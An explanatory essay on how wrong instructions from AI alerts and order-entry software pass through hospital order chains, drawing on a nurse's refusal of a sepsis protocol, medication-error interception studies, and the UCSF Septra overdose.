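# When AI agents direct people: how wrong instructions spread through organizations

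## From machine advice to machine instructions

Organizations have long used software to inform their workers, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have now begun to give them instructions as well. For example, when a hospital program flags a patient, a nurse has a protocol to follow. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and can send messages, place orders or assign work. It might draft a prescription that other people will fill and administer. Some of these instructions are wrong, and how much harm they do depends partly on whether the people who receive them stop them or pass them on.

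### The Hart case

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, published in February 2026, describes how a nurse stopped an instruction from being carried out. Adam Hart, who has worked at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart was still listening to the crew's report, the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. The charge nurse, who supervises the shift, followed the protocol and told him to put the woman in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

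When Hart examined the patient, he found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, a tube that connects someone with failing kidneys to a machine that filters their blood. Such a patient may be unable to clear a large volume of fluid, and Hart warned that it could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give her the fluid anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

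The story comes from Hart, and there are two versions of it. In Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), which draws on an Associated Press report, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids, with no mention of dopamine. The hospital told Scientific American that it could not comment on a specific case and that it sees AI as supporting its staff's judgment, not superseding it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown and, having no date for the event, uses the article's publication date. Neither news account includes the patient's record, so the claim that the fluids were dangerous rests on Hart's clinical judgment, which is reasonable. Both versions give the same sequence: a flag, a protocol, an objection, a supervisor who repeated the protocol, and a physician who changed the treatment.

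The flag was a prediction that this patient probably had sepsis, and it did not specify what anyone should do. The protocol already paired the flag with a treatment, and the charge nurse turned that treatment into an order to a particular nurse. Hospitals build many such links. IBJ's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a fuller text of the Associated Press report, describes programs in hundreds of hospitals that flag emergencies and "trigger step-by-step action plans for care". When the order reached Hart, nobody had decided that this woman needed fluids. The software had estimated a risk, the people who wrote the protocol had made a decision about septic patients in general, and the charge nurse had applied it before Hart examined the patient.

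Hart's objection could have led the staff to reconsider the fluids, since the protocol had not taken the catheter into account. Instead, the charge nurse pointed back to the alert. This shifted the burden of proof to Hart, who had to justify withholding the fluids while nobody had to justify giving them.

### Advice and instruction

That burden is the best way to tell an instruction from advice, and Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, also found it outside hospitals. They interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly used AI systems at work: six physicians, five bank employees and five people whose work involved scheduling, hiring or allocating resources, from crew members at a chain to a recruiting director. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers compared the cases by asking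 who issued the decision that counted, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

They sorted the systems into three roles. An assistant supports a worker who makes the decision, as when software marks a possible anomaly on a scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. An arbiter makes the decision and leaves a worker to explain it, as when underwriting software denies a loan. A manager directs the work.

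Some of the software in the manager role only made recommendations. Lee and colleagues still classed it as a manager because the institution expected people to follow its output and to justify themselves only when they departed from it. The recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." With an assistant, evaluating and overriding the output were part of normal professional practice.

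An instruction sets what a person is expected to do, and anyone who departs from it has to justify doing so. Advice is a suggestion that the person is expected to weigh before deciding. Neither the wording of a message nor whether people obey it determines which it is. One crew member told the researchers that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after someone came to check, then drifted back to their own arrangements. The system's schedules were still instructions when staff ignored them.

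The study is small, and each role came almost entirely from one industry, so it cannot show whether the role or the industry produced what people reported. It classed hospital AI as an assistant, but all six of its healthcare participants were physicians, and Hart is a nurse. A sepsis flag that a physician may weigh as advice reached him as an instruction, backed by a protocol and a supervisor. The same output can therefore be advice to one person and an instruction to another, so it is risky to call a system "only advisory" based on what its first user is allowed to do with the output.

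Written rules can create the same burden. In the United States, the federal agency that runs Medicare scores hospitals on a sepsis measure, SEP-1, which calls for giving the sickest septic patients 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram of body weight, or more than two liters for a 75-kilogram person. When hospital staff asked about patients with heart failure or end-stage kidney disease, Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock Part II* (2015) replied that the measure did not exclude them, that trials including such patients had not noted harm from the fluids, and that staff could give the fluid slowly. It added that SEP-1 "is not a mandate for care" and that physicians should use their best judgment. But passing the measure still required the full volume, so if a physician chose to give less, the case counted against the hospital.

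ICD10monitor's *Important Update* reports that since January 2022 a smaller volume of fluid has met the rule if the clinician documents the reason for it, while the full volume needs no reason. Under a sepsis guide for emergency staff at LLUMC, Loma Linda University's medical center in California, a clinician who gives less fluid because the patient's blood pressure has recovered can enter that reason in the follow-up alert. Without that entry, the guide calls for the full amount.

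Neither Scientific American nor Euronews reports whether St. Rose built its protocol on this measure. If it did, the difference between the two versions of Hart's story matters more. Under the 2015 answers, slowly infusing the full volume could have met the measure, but giving dopamine instead of fluids would have failed it. The physician either adjusted the instruction or overrode it, depending on which account is right.

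Lee and colleagues also describe a gap between accountability and authority. In their terms, whoever issues a consequential decision has authority, and whoever must justify it, explain it or absorb its consequences has accountability. The gap was widest among the bank employees, who had to answer to customers for loan decisions made by software. One loan officer had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite decisions, and could offer the one who was denied little more than an apology. Two branch managers said that, from experience, they judged bankruptcies differently when they followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster, but the system gave them few ways to record the exception.

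The physicians in the study reported no such gap, because they made the decisions and were responsible for them. A nurse in Hart's position seems closer to the bank employees. If he had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, he could have been held responsible because he hung the bag.

### The order chain

Most hospital treatment starts as an order. A clinician enters it in an order entry system, the software that holds orders for drugs, tests and treatments, and other people carry it out. The people and machines that handle the order make up the order chain, and each has access to different information.

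The prescriber, usually a physician, sees the patient, knows the history and the reason for the treatment, and can change the order or decide not to write it. The software may then warn about an allergy or an unusual dose, for example. Next, the pharmacist sees the order alongside the patient's other drugs, allergies and laboratory results, and can hold it and call the prescriber. The pharmacist can catch a dose that is too high for failing kidneys, but may well miss an order entered for the wrong patient, because an ordinary drug at an ordinary dose gives no reason to stop.

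A technician or an automated cabinet checks the product against the order when dispensing it. This check can catch the wrong vial or strength, but not a mistake in the order itself. The nurse is the last member of staff in the chain and often the only one who has the order, the product and the patient in the same place. A nurse can withhold the drug and query it, which is how a catheter below the collarbone came to matter.

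Patients can also catch errors if they are awake and know what they normally take, and they can refuse treatment. ICD10monitor notes that a patient who declines the fluids no longer counts toward the sepsis measure, though few patients would know to decline unless a clinician told them.

So everyone in the chain has some information that the others lack, which is the main reason to hope the chain will stop a bad order. But information also gets lost along the way. The prescriber knows why the patient is getting the drug, while the nurse may have only a name, a dose and a time, which makes it hard to notice when the order no longer serves its purpose. Emergencies also shorten the chain. In Hart's case, neither account mentions a prescriber or a pharmacist between the flag and the bedside, and the physician who changed the treatment got involved because they overheard an argument.

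Hospitals also keep unusually good records of what staff were told to do and what they did. For the sepsis measure, Quality Reporting Center explains, a physician's order has to show the volume of fluid and either the rate or the duration, but proof that the patient received the fluid has to come from the nurses' notes or the fluid record. Because hospitals record orders and actions separately, researchers can look for where an error entered and where somebody stopped it. Hospitals have counted drug errors for decades, through chart reviews, incident reports and direct observation of nurses, and researchers have been able to study wards before and after software began carrying their orders. No other kind of workplace offers as much evidence on what people do with a wrong instruction from a machine.

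This evidence requires care when applied to other settings. Hospital staff are trained and licensed to question orders, and doing so is part of a pharmacist's job. A warehouse or a shop has nobody in that role, so people there probably catch fewer errors than hospital staff do. Most of the software in the older studies followed fixed rules and could not give arguments for its output or send reminders. Counts can also easily miss successful interceptions. Hart's is publicly known because he told reporters about it.

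### Where agents now stand

AI agents have begun to write the first draft of medical orders. Oracle (2026), a large vendor of hospital records software, announced in February that its Clinical AI Agent could listen to an appointment and draft orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and refilled prescriptions, and follow-up visits, for the physician to review and approve. According to HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026), when a clinician mentions a drug, the system infers the likely dose, frequency and preferred pharmacy. It bases these inferences on the patient's earlier orders and the physician's habits, so a wrong one is likely to look familiar to the reviewing physician.

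Epic, whose records software has the largest share of the US hospital market, released a similar feature, AI Charting, that month. It drafts the visit note and queues orders based on the conversation. An Epic vice president told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review suggested orders before placing them, and that Epic and its customers monitor, among other things, how many changes clinicians make to the drafts. A low number could mean that the drafts are good or that clinicians review them hastily.

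In August, four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began piloting Epic's redesigned office visit. According to Epic, a physician assistant there spent the first fifteen minutes of an appointment examining a patient's incisions from open-heart surgery, taking photographs and talking about diet, while the software drafted orders for the ointments and medications they had discussed.

Such a draft is advice to the clinician, but once she approves it, it becomes an instruction under her name to everyone who handles the order after her. Her approval puts a person's authority behind a machine's output, as the charge nurse's order did in Henderson. Neither company's announcement describes a label that would show the pharmacist or the nurse which parts of the order the software inferred.

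Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) reports that early adopters are already using Agent Factory, Epic's platform that lets hospitals build their own agents without writing code, and that Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reports that by October the company was looking at agents for the visits themselves.

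Other agents already skip the drafting stage. Scientific American reports that an agent called Sofiya at Mount Sinai in New York phones patients before a heart procedure to give them instructions and answer their questions, which saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse there testified that nurses still have to check its work. In a Utah pilot, a chatbot renews prescriptions. Outside medicine, crew members interviewed by Lee and colleagues took their assignments from scheduling software, which one compared to "a new manager". In at least one shop, the human staff report to a language model.

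### Three views of what people do

People who think about these systems disagree over what happens when an instruction is wrong. Some expect the people down the line to catch it, because each has different information and a professional duty to use it. On this view, putting an agent at the top changes little as long as those checks stay in place. Others expect people to pass on what the machine tells them, because the instruction looks like any other, questioning it takes time and can strain goodwill, and everyone assumes that someone else has checked. A third group thinks both views focus on the wrong error. If the software is more accurate than the people who override it, many overrides make things worse, and people should override it less often.

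All three camps can find support in the Hart case, where Hart caught the order and the charge nurse passed it on. The third camp would ask whether other patients flagged for sepsis would do better if nurses felt freer to refuse. In a 2021 study of emergency patients who met the criteria for sepsis, summarized by ICD10monitor, 60 to 75 percent left the hospital without a sepsis diagnosis, and 19 to 36 percent had a plausible risk factor for harm from large volumes of fluid. The study did not examine whether any patients were harmed. Those figures suggest that a nurse who doubts a flag will often have good reason. But Erica Remer, the emergency physician who wrote the summary, favors screening broadly because patients can die if their sepsis is missed.

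Much of the disagreement is over facts that someone could measure, such as whether people examine a machine's orders as closely as its advice, and whether the people in the chain miss the same errors. Suppose a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one wrong order in five. If their misses are unrelated, one wrong order in 25 gets past both of them, but if they rely on the same screen and miss the same orders, one in five does. The case for fewer overrides depends less on overall accuracy than on how often the person is right when person and machine disagree, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Noticing an error also doesn't help the patient if the person who notices it has no authority to refuse the order.

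## The view that people down the line will catch a wrong order

People who trust the order chain argue that a wrong order drafted by software reaches the patient only if a prescriber, a pharmacist and a nurse all miss the mistake. Each of them can see something that the software can't.

The argument is most convincing when no record contains the missing fact. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models will always lack some of what clinicians notice, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. UC Davis Health spent about a year testing BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and sent nurses alerts. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital said only that the alerts offered no clear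 advantage over its existing monitors.

### The clinician's acceptance

Hospital officials use this argument to explain why they are comfortable with AI on their wards. Under the usual arrangement in 2026, software may recommend a treatment and build the order, but a clinician has to accept the order before anything happens. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that its AI monitoring tools support clinicians and that decisions remain with care teams. St. Rose said much the same when asked about the Hart case. Epic, a vendor, gives the same assurance by requiring clinicians to review suggested orders.

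Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, call this arrangement "human-confirmed execution". The software prepares an order ready for release, and a person must first give explicit, informed authorization for that particular case. This is the middle of their five levels of autonomy. At the next level up, the software acts without anyone authorizing each case. They regard the higher levels as optional. The requirement that authorization be informed is important because a click doesn't show that the clinician examined anything.

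Utah, where a chatbot already renews prescriptions, has tried to define what counts as a real review by a clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the state's AI office posted on November 24 for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, a licensed provider must evaluate each output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. It would not be enough to check a sample of outputs, check them after the fact, or confirm only that the system ran or that a form is complete. The draft also excludes arrangements that let an output through when the clinician does nothing, and reviews by clinicians who are too overloaded, rushed or poorly informed to assess each output properly. That last exclusion could disqualify many routine approvals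 made at the end of a shift. The office describes the text as "not set in stone".

A clinician who accepts an order need not be responsible for everything. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association wants physicians, developers and health organizations each to answer for their own part. But none of these statements includes a figure for how often the checks work. The figures come from older studies, in which people checked orders written by other people.

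### What the Boston studies counted

Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, followed adult patients on 11 units of two Boston hospitals for six months in 1993. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least once a day, asked the staff about errors and read every patient's record. When they found a possible error, someone from the same profession as the people involved interviewed them and promised confidentiality. The team identified 334 errors that injured or could have injured a patient, and sorted them by the stage at which they occurred.

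| Stage of the error | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's order | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Transcription and verification | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispensing | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse's administration | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made 86 percent of the interceptions and pharmacists 12 percent. *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates, Cullen and colleagues, 1995) reports almost the same results, with 48 percent of ordering errors intercepted and none of the administration errors. The two papers analyze the same patients, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

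The study by Leape and colleagues gives this view considerable support. Staff who worked mostly from handwritten orders stopped nearly half of the physicians' dangerous errors, including 35 of 50 wrong doses. Leape and colleagues acknowledged that having many "handlers" creates more opportunities for error, but argued that it also makes someone more likely to catch another person's mistake. They estimated that the patients received about 700,000 doses, with a serious error in roughly five of every 10,000.

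However, "nearly half" doesn't support the claim that most wrong orders are stopped along the way. Of the 130 physician errors, 67 got through, and 41 of those hurt the patient. People at different points in a chain do have different information, but some of them just have less of it. Pharmacists stopped only eight of the errors, while nurses stopped 55, partly because pharmacists sometimes lacked the laboratory results and clinical details needed to recognize a bad order.

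Allergies are a useful test of this view because the hospitals had many checks against allergy errors. At one of the two hospitals, as many as six people could record an allergy, and staff were supposed to check for it at every stage. Physicians still ordered drugs for 15 patients whose charts documented an allergy to them, sometimes writing the order directly below the warning. Nurses stopped ten of these orders and gave the drug in the other five cases. Leape and colleagues wrote that prevention based on inspection had achieved little in other settings. They wanted systems that made errors harder to commit, rather than reliance on people checking one another.

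Interception collapses at the bedside, where staff caught two errors out of 126, because nobody is left to check after the nurse. Defenders of the chain can fairly reply that this figure is weak evidence about orders that go wrong at the top, since a nurse who sets an infusion pump wrongly has not received a wrong order. They are mostly right, because only 55 of the events involved more than one stage, so at least 71 of the bedside errors arose there alone. But some of the 126 were failures to catch someone else's mistake, because the investigators counted a prescribed overdose that reached the patient as an error by the physician, the pharmacist and the nurse, each of whom could have prevented it.

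Therefore, the later a machine's error enters the chain, the fewer people are left to catch it. An order that Oracle's software drafts for a physician enters at the start, so everyone in the chain can still catch a mistake. A sepsis alert that becomes a nurse's task through a protocol enters near the end, as it did for Hart. When an agent phones a patient with instructions before a procedure, the patient may be the only person left who could notice a mistake.

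### Errors that are easy to see

Cho, Park and colleagues (2014) reported a much higher interception rate in South Korea. For *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, they observed nurses in two surgical intensive care units in 2008, twelve years after the hospital had installed its first order entry system. They examined 534 computerized prescriptions for high-risk drugs and found 360 errors. By their count, nurses intercepted 339 of these, or 94 percent. They compared this favorably with the 86 percent from Boston, but the Boston figure is the nurses' share of all interceptions. The Boston nurses caught 55 of the physicians' 130 errors, or 42 percent.

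The 94 percent figure needs careful interpretation. In 337 of the 360 errors, the prescriber had left something out, usually the route (whether the drug goes into a vein or a muscle, for example) or the fluid to dilute it in. The nurses filled the gap from the unit's written protocol, and the researchers counted an interception whenever a nurse followed that protocol. In ten cases, the nurse followed it and the patient still received the drug incorrectly.

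Nurses did much worse when the problem was the dose. Thirteen errors involved an unclear dose, and in eight of them the patient received too much furosemide, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The observers saw nobody call the physician to check. Cho and colleagues generally did not judge whether a clearly written dose was right for the patient, because the right dose for people so ill was often disputed. Their count therefore leaves out most orders that were complete and legible but wrong, which are the kind that should worry a hospital with an AI system.

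This difference seems to me the most useful thing in the study.

A nurse will notice if an order leaves out the route, because she can't give the drug without it, but she may not notice a dose that is wrong but plausible. Software that drafts orders fills in missing details, and Oracle's agent does so with likely values. It should therefore produce few of the errors that the Korean nurses caught, and perhaps more of those they missed.

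The study also shows that a formal check may not work in practice. The hospital had a process for pharmacists to review prescriptions, but the researchers saw no pharmacist intervene, which they attributed to a shortage of clinical pharmacists.

An error in a chemotherapy order can get past everyone who handles it. *Characteristics of medication errors with parenteral cytotoxic drugs* analyzes 60 investigated errors with chemotherapy given by injection or infusion. Of these, 25 began with doctors who were prescribing or transcribing, and 18 of the 25 were doses that were too high. All 25 reached the patient, and staff learned of them from a bad reaction or noticed them later. Nurses stopped some errors that began in the pharmacy. Investigated errors can't show how often staff catch wrong orders, because an order that a pharmacist corrected by telephone would probably never have been among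 them.

Critics of the chain also suspect that a neatly printed wrong order gets less scrutiny than a scrawled one. The nearest evidence is from a London intensive care unit that replaced handwritten charts with order entry software in 2002. In *Medication errors*, Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005) compared the errors the unit's pharmacist found in his daily reviews before and after the change. He found 69 errors in 1,036 handwritten prescriptions (6.7 percent) and 117 in 2,429 computerized ones (4.8 percent). But all three intercepted errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient were in computerized prescriptions. In one, a prescriber using pull-down menus ordered 7 milligrams of diamorphine, a strong opioid, per kilogram of body weight instead of 7 milligrams in total, potentially a 70-fold overdose.

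In *What do we know about medication errors made via a CPOE system*, a commentary on the London study, Koppel (2005) stressed that the more serious errors had occurred only with the computerized physician order entry (CPOE) software. There were only three such errors, though. If handwritten prescriptions had contained them at the same rate, a sample of 1,036 would still have included none about 28 percent of the time.

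A pharmacist or nurse also caught all three, so the tidy presentation did not hide them. Overall, staff in London intercepted 34 errors that could have caused harm, while four others led to harm or extra monitoring. That is about the best ratio that defenders of this view can cite. One of the four was a 500-milligram dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that the kidneys clear, for a patient who was producing no urine. The same dose would be unremarkable for many other patients. Shulman and colleagues did not show staff the same wrong order in both forms, so their data do not test the suspicion about neat orders, which remains plausible.

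### Catches and misses that nobody records

All of these rates are based on errors that somebody discovered. In London, a mistake that the pharmacist overlooked would normally not have been counted. Koppel adds that studies of prescribing mostly count errors that never affect a patient. Leape, quoted in Relias Media's *Doctors make more med errors than nurses*, warned hospitals that self-reports and spot checks would probably give them a deceptively low error rate.

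The Boston figures show signs of this problem. Of the 67 prescribing errors by physicians that nobody stopped, 41 hurt the patient, compared with 40 of the 124 unstopped errors at the bedside. Prescribing errors may be more dangerous, but the same pattern would appear if the investigators missed many of the unstopped prescribing errors that did no harm.

Defenders of this view answer that successful catches go unrecorded too. Leape and colleagues give the example of a nurse who questions an order over the telephone and gets the physician to change it before she writes it down. The true interception rate depends on how many catches and how many failures went unrecorded. Suppose the Boston team missed 65 dangerous orders, half as many as it found. The true interception rate at ordering would be 32 percent instead of 48 if all 65 reached patients, and 66 percent if nurses stopped them all.

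*Recovery from Medical Errors* (Rothschild and colleagues, 2006), a study of a ten-bed coronary care unit, offers some support for this view. It identified 142 errors that nurses caught. They stopped 69 percent of these before the error reached the patient and limited the harm from the rest. Observers saw 86 of the errors in 150 hours, while incident reports over 147 days supplied the other 56, so nurses probably catch far more errors than they report. The study counted only errors that nurses caught, so 69 percent is not the share of all errors that they stop before the patient is affected.

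Other estimates vary widely with the method. Ann Rogers and colleagues had 502 critical care nurses keep logbooks for 28 days (*Registered nurses are key to detecting, correcting, and preventing medical errors*). Of these, 184 recorded a total of 367 errors, or less than one per participating nurse. *Nurses' role in medical error recovery*, a review by Gaffney, Hatcher and Milligan (2016), cites studies in which nurses may recover as many as one error per shift. *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, a survey by Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010), reports that nearly a quarter of the errors were potentially lethal.

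When a nurse corrects a wrong order without recording the correction, only the current patient benefits. In the Korean units, when nurses correctly gave a drug despite a faulty prescription, about 60 percent of the time they recorded it as prescribed rather than as given. Anyone reading the chart later would have seen the original mistake but not the correction. A hospital that judged its ordering software by such records would have little idea how often its nurses were correcting orders.

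### The prescriber as a checker

In all of these studies, pharmacists and nurses did the checking, and physicians had written most of the orders themselves. When software drafts the order, the physician becomes a checker too. Officials who rely on the clinician's acceptance of the draft are relying on this new check, but none of the counts from Boston, London or Korea measures how often prescribers notice mistakes in orders they did not write.

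Pharmacists and nurses still check an order after software drafts it and a prescriber reviews it, but they may not go on catching errors at the old rate. Those who see the arrangement as a pure gain assume that they will. On that assumption, if prescribers caught half of the bad drafts and later staff caught half of the rest, only a quarter would reach patients. In *Strategies used by critical care nurses*, a focus-group study, nurses described eight ways of spotting errors, including knowing the patient, the plan of care and the "players". A nurse may learn, for instance, that one resident tends to order doses on the high side. If software drafted the order, the resident's name is still on it, but the nurse's knowledge of the resident is a poorer guide to possible errors.

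Pharmacists are beginning to get their information from software too. HLTH reported in July 2026 that Advocate Health, a US hospital system, had introduced an agent that reads a patient's history, medications and progress notes and writes a short summary for the pharmacist who verifies the orders. This could fix a problem that Leape's team found in 1993, when pharmacists approved bad orders because they lacked a laboratory result. But if the summary doesn't mention that the patient's kidneys are failing and the pharmacist doesn't open the full chart, she may approve an order she should have stopped.

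## The view that people pass on what the machine tells them

Hospitals installed order entry software largely to prevent errors like those Leape's team counted in Boston, and it did prevent many of them. People who hold the second view accept this, but they worry about the wrong orders that remain, each of which may pass through several people without anyone examining it closely.

### What happened to errors when hospitals gave up paper

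*Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) reports that David Bates, who co-wrote the Boston studies, later found that order entry reduced medication errors by up to 80 percent. Other researchers also reported large reductions. But most compared a hospital before and after it installed the software, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have affected the results.

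*Impact of computerized physician order entry on medication prescription errors* (Colpaert, Claus and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by studying paper and software prescribing at the same time. In the spring of 2004, a surgical intensive care department at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium used software for eight beds and still used paper for the other 14. An independent nurse assigned patients to the units at random, and the same physicians rotated through all the units. For five weeks, a clinical pharmacist checked the orders of randomly chosen patients without the staff knowing about the study.

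| Type of error | Software (1,286 orders) | Paper (1,224 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, no potential for harm | 9 | 225 |
| Potentially harmful, intercepted | 12 | 46 |
| Potentially harmful, not intercepted, no harm | 21 | 48 |
| Harmed the patient | 2 | 12 |
| All errors | 44 (3.4%) | 331 (27.0%) |

Three quarters of the difference came from minor errors, many of them illegible or incomplete orders. The software also reduced the number of potentially harmful errors that nobody caught, which was 60 with paper orders and 23 with software.

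These figures also give a rough test of whether staff catch a smaller share of errors when orders come from a screen, although Colpaert and colleagues did not make this comparison. Staff intercepted 46 of the 106 potentially harmful errors in paper orders (43 percent) and 12 of the 35 in software orders (34 percent). This gap is in the direction the second view predicts, but with so few errors it could easily be due to chance. One of the 12 was a tenfold overdose of a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. The clinical pharmacist who caught it was apparently the one checking orders for the study, so staff may have caught a smaller share on an ordinary day.

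The software worked well partly because physicians seldom had to type a dose. When they chose a drug, they saw the usual prescription already filled in, with separate versions for patients whose kidneys or liver were failing. But some of these templates specified the wrong form of a drug, and the hospital corrected them only after the study. These errors were minor, but a physician who accepted such a template passed on a mistake that nobody treating the patient had made.

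The software also produced errors that were rare with paper orders. Physicians ordered the same drug twice, for example, though staff caught every duplicate that could have caused harm. Because the software made it hard to see the previous day's laboratory orders, physicians also forgot to order blood tests for drug levels, or kept ordering them after the patient had stopped taking the drug.

### Errors that the software encouraged

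Ross Koppel, the sociologist who wrote the commentary on the London study, had already led research on such errors at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. For *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), he and his colleagues surveyed 261 of the hospital's junior doctors, ran five focus groups, conducted 32 interviews, and followed doctors and nurses as they worked. They identified 22 types of error that the order-entry software made more likely.

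One type of error arose because doctors mistook information about the pharmacy's stock for clinical guidelines. The software displayed the doses that the pharmacy had decided to buy, which were not advice, but some doctors used them to decide how much to prescribe. If the pharmacy stocked a drug only in 10-milligram tablets, for instance, a doctor might conclude that 10 milligrams was a normal dose and give it to a patient who needed less.

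Another type came from how the software divided a patient's record. A doctor might have to look through as many as 20 screens to see all of a patient's drugs. Some doctors therefore ordered a new prescription without canceling the old one, and the patient could receive both.

Doctors also ordered drugs for the wrong patient. Patients' names were close together in small type and did not appear on every screen. Sometimes the previous doctor had not logged out, so the next one entered an order in a record that was already open.

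About three quarters of the junior doctors reported seeing these risks, and the researchers concluded that the risks arose at least weekly. Critics replied that the study covered one hospital and one outdated system. According to Chin, the software dated from the late 1960s, its manufacturer had stopped selling it in the late 1990s, and the hospital replaced it in 2004. Bates added that the researchers had not measured whether order entry raised or lowered the error rate. Koppel agreed that the system was old and that newer systems had fixed many of its problems, but he had seen them introduce new problems. Bates agreed that a new system can create errors as well as prevent them.

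The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. The Ghent results, published the following year, fit both positions because the software there prevented most errors but introduced a few new ones. Koppel's study lists ways software can lead people into error, so it can't show how much harm those errors do in total.

For *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), two pharmacists reviewed 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites and judged that 1,308 were related to order entry software. They found that the software had helped cause the error in 171 of these, or about 7 percent of all the reports. The other 1,137 were people's mistakes that a better system might have prevented. But the reports were often too vague to establish a cause, and like the Boston counts, they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

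None of these counts shows what people were thinking when they let a wrong order through. The best evidence of their thinking comes from a single overdose, because a senior physician at the hospital interviewed everyone involved and published what they told him.

### The overdose at UCSF

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ tablets as a single dose.

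Robert Wachter, who was UCSF's chief of hospital medicine, centered his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case. He also described it in detail in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015).

The overdose began with an attempt to correct an order. According to Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, a resident (a doctor in training) had first ordered the drug in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, as is common for children. The pharmacist told her to change the order to 160 milligrams, or one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose, but the software had kept the unit from her first order and recorded 160 milligrams for every kilogram the boy weighed.

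Each double-strength tablet contains 160 milligrams of trimethoprim, one of the drug's two active ingredients, according to Pfizer's *SEPTRA*. The software would multiply 160 by the boy's weight in kilograms and then divide by 160 to get the number of tablets, which would therefore equal his weight in kilograms. A dose of 38½ tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms, or 85 pounds, and that the order called for 6,160 milligrams of trimethoprim instead of 160.

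The software warned the resident about the dose, but she ignored the alert. The number on her screen was the one she had meant to enter. Wachter explained in a talk covered by Seegert (2015), in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, that the people involved saw what they expected to see. They missed the unit beside the number. They had also learned to expect little from alerts, which appeared constantly and looked much the same whether a discrepancy was trivial or dangerous. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Wachter said that physicians got 30,000 to 40,000 medication alerts a month, apparently a total for the whole hospital.

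The order then went to the pharmacist. According to The Digital Doctor's *The Pharmacist*, UCSF required the pediatric pharmacist to approve every order before it went from a doctor to a nurse. If he was the pharmacist who had requested the change, he expected to see 160, and he did. He got an alert too and ignored it. He shared a room the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists, and he was also getting alerts on his other orders. The nurse later took his approval as evidence that the dose was right.

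The order then went to a robot that UCSF had bought for $7 million to pack its drugs. Rough Type, the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, quotes Wachter's account of how the robot sealed the tablets in barcoded packages and bound them together on half a dozen plastic rings. Pharmacists had once checked the robot's work, but the hospital dropped that step because the robot was so accurate. It again packed exactly what the order called for.

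Wachter thinks a technician counting tablets out of a jar would have stopped about halfway to ask the pharmacist what was going on. That seems likely, but handling an absurd quantity of a drug doesn't always make people stop. PSNet, a patient safety website run by a US government agency, describes a nurse who misread a correct computerized order for 800 milligrams of phenytoin, a drug for seizures, as 8,000 milligrams. The correct dose needed four vials, but the nurse collected 32 from three dispensing machines and used two intravenous bags to give the drug. The patient died minutes later. Nobody had ordered the overdose, and no machine had shown it as correct.

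The nurse in San Francisco told Wachter that the order had seemed strange. She had been on the staff for about ten months, in her first job after nursing school, and was covering an unfamiliar floor that evening. She didn't want to look foolish, and she didn't feel that she really had permission to stop and check. She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she believed that her barcode scanner would settle the question. When she scanned the first tablet, the system indicated that she needed 38 more.

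A barcode scan compares the product in the nurse's hand with the order. It can reveal that she has the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not that the order is mistaken, because the system treats the order as correct. The nurse treated the scan as confirmation of the dose and went ahead. The system would have required all the tablets whether the order was right or wrong, so the scan gave her no information about the dose. If she thought beforehand that there was an even chance the dose was wrong, she should have thought the same afterward.

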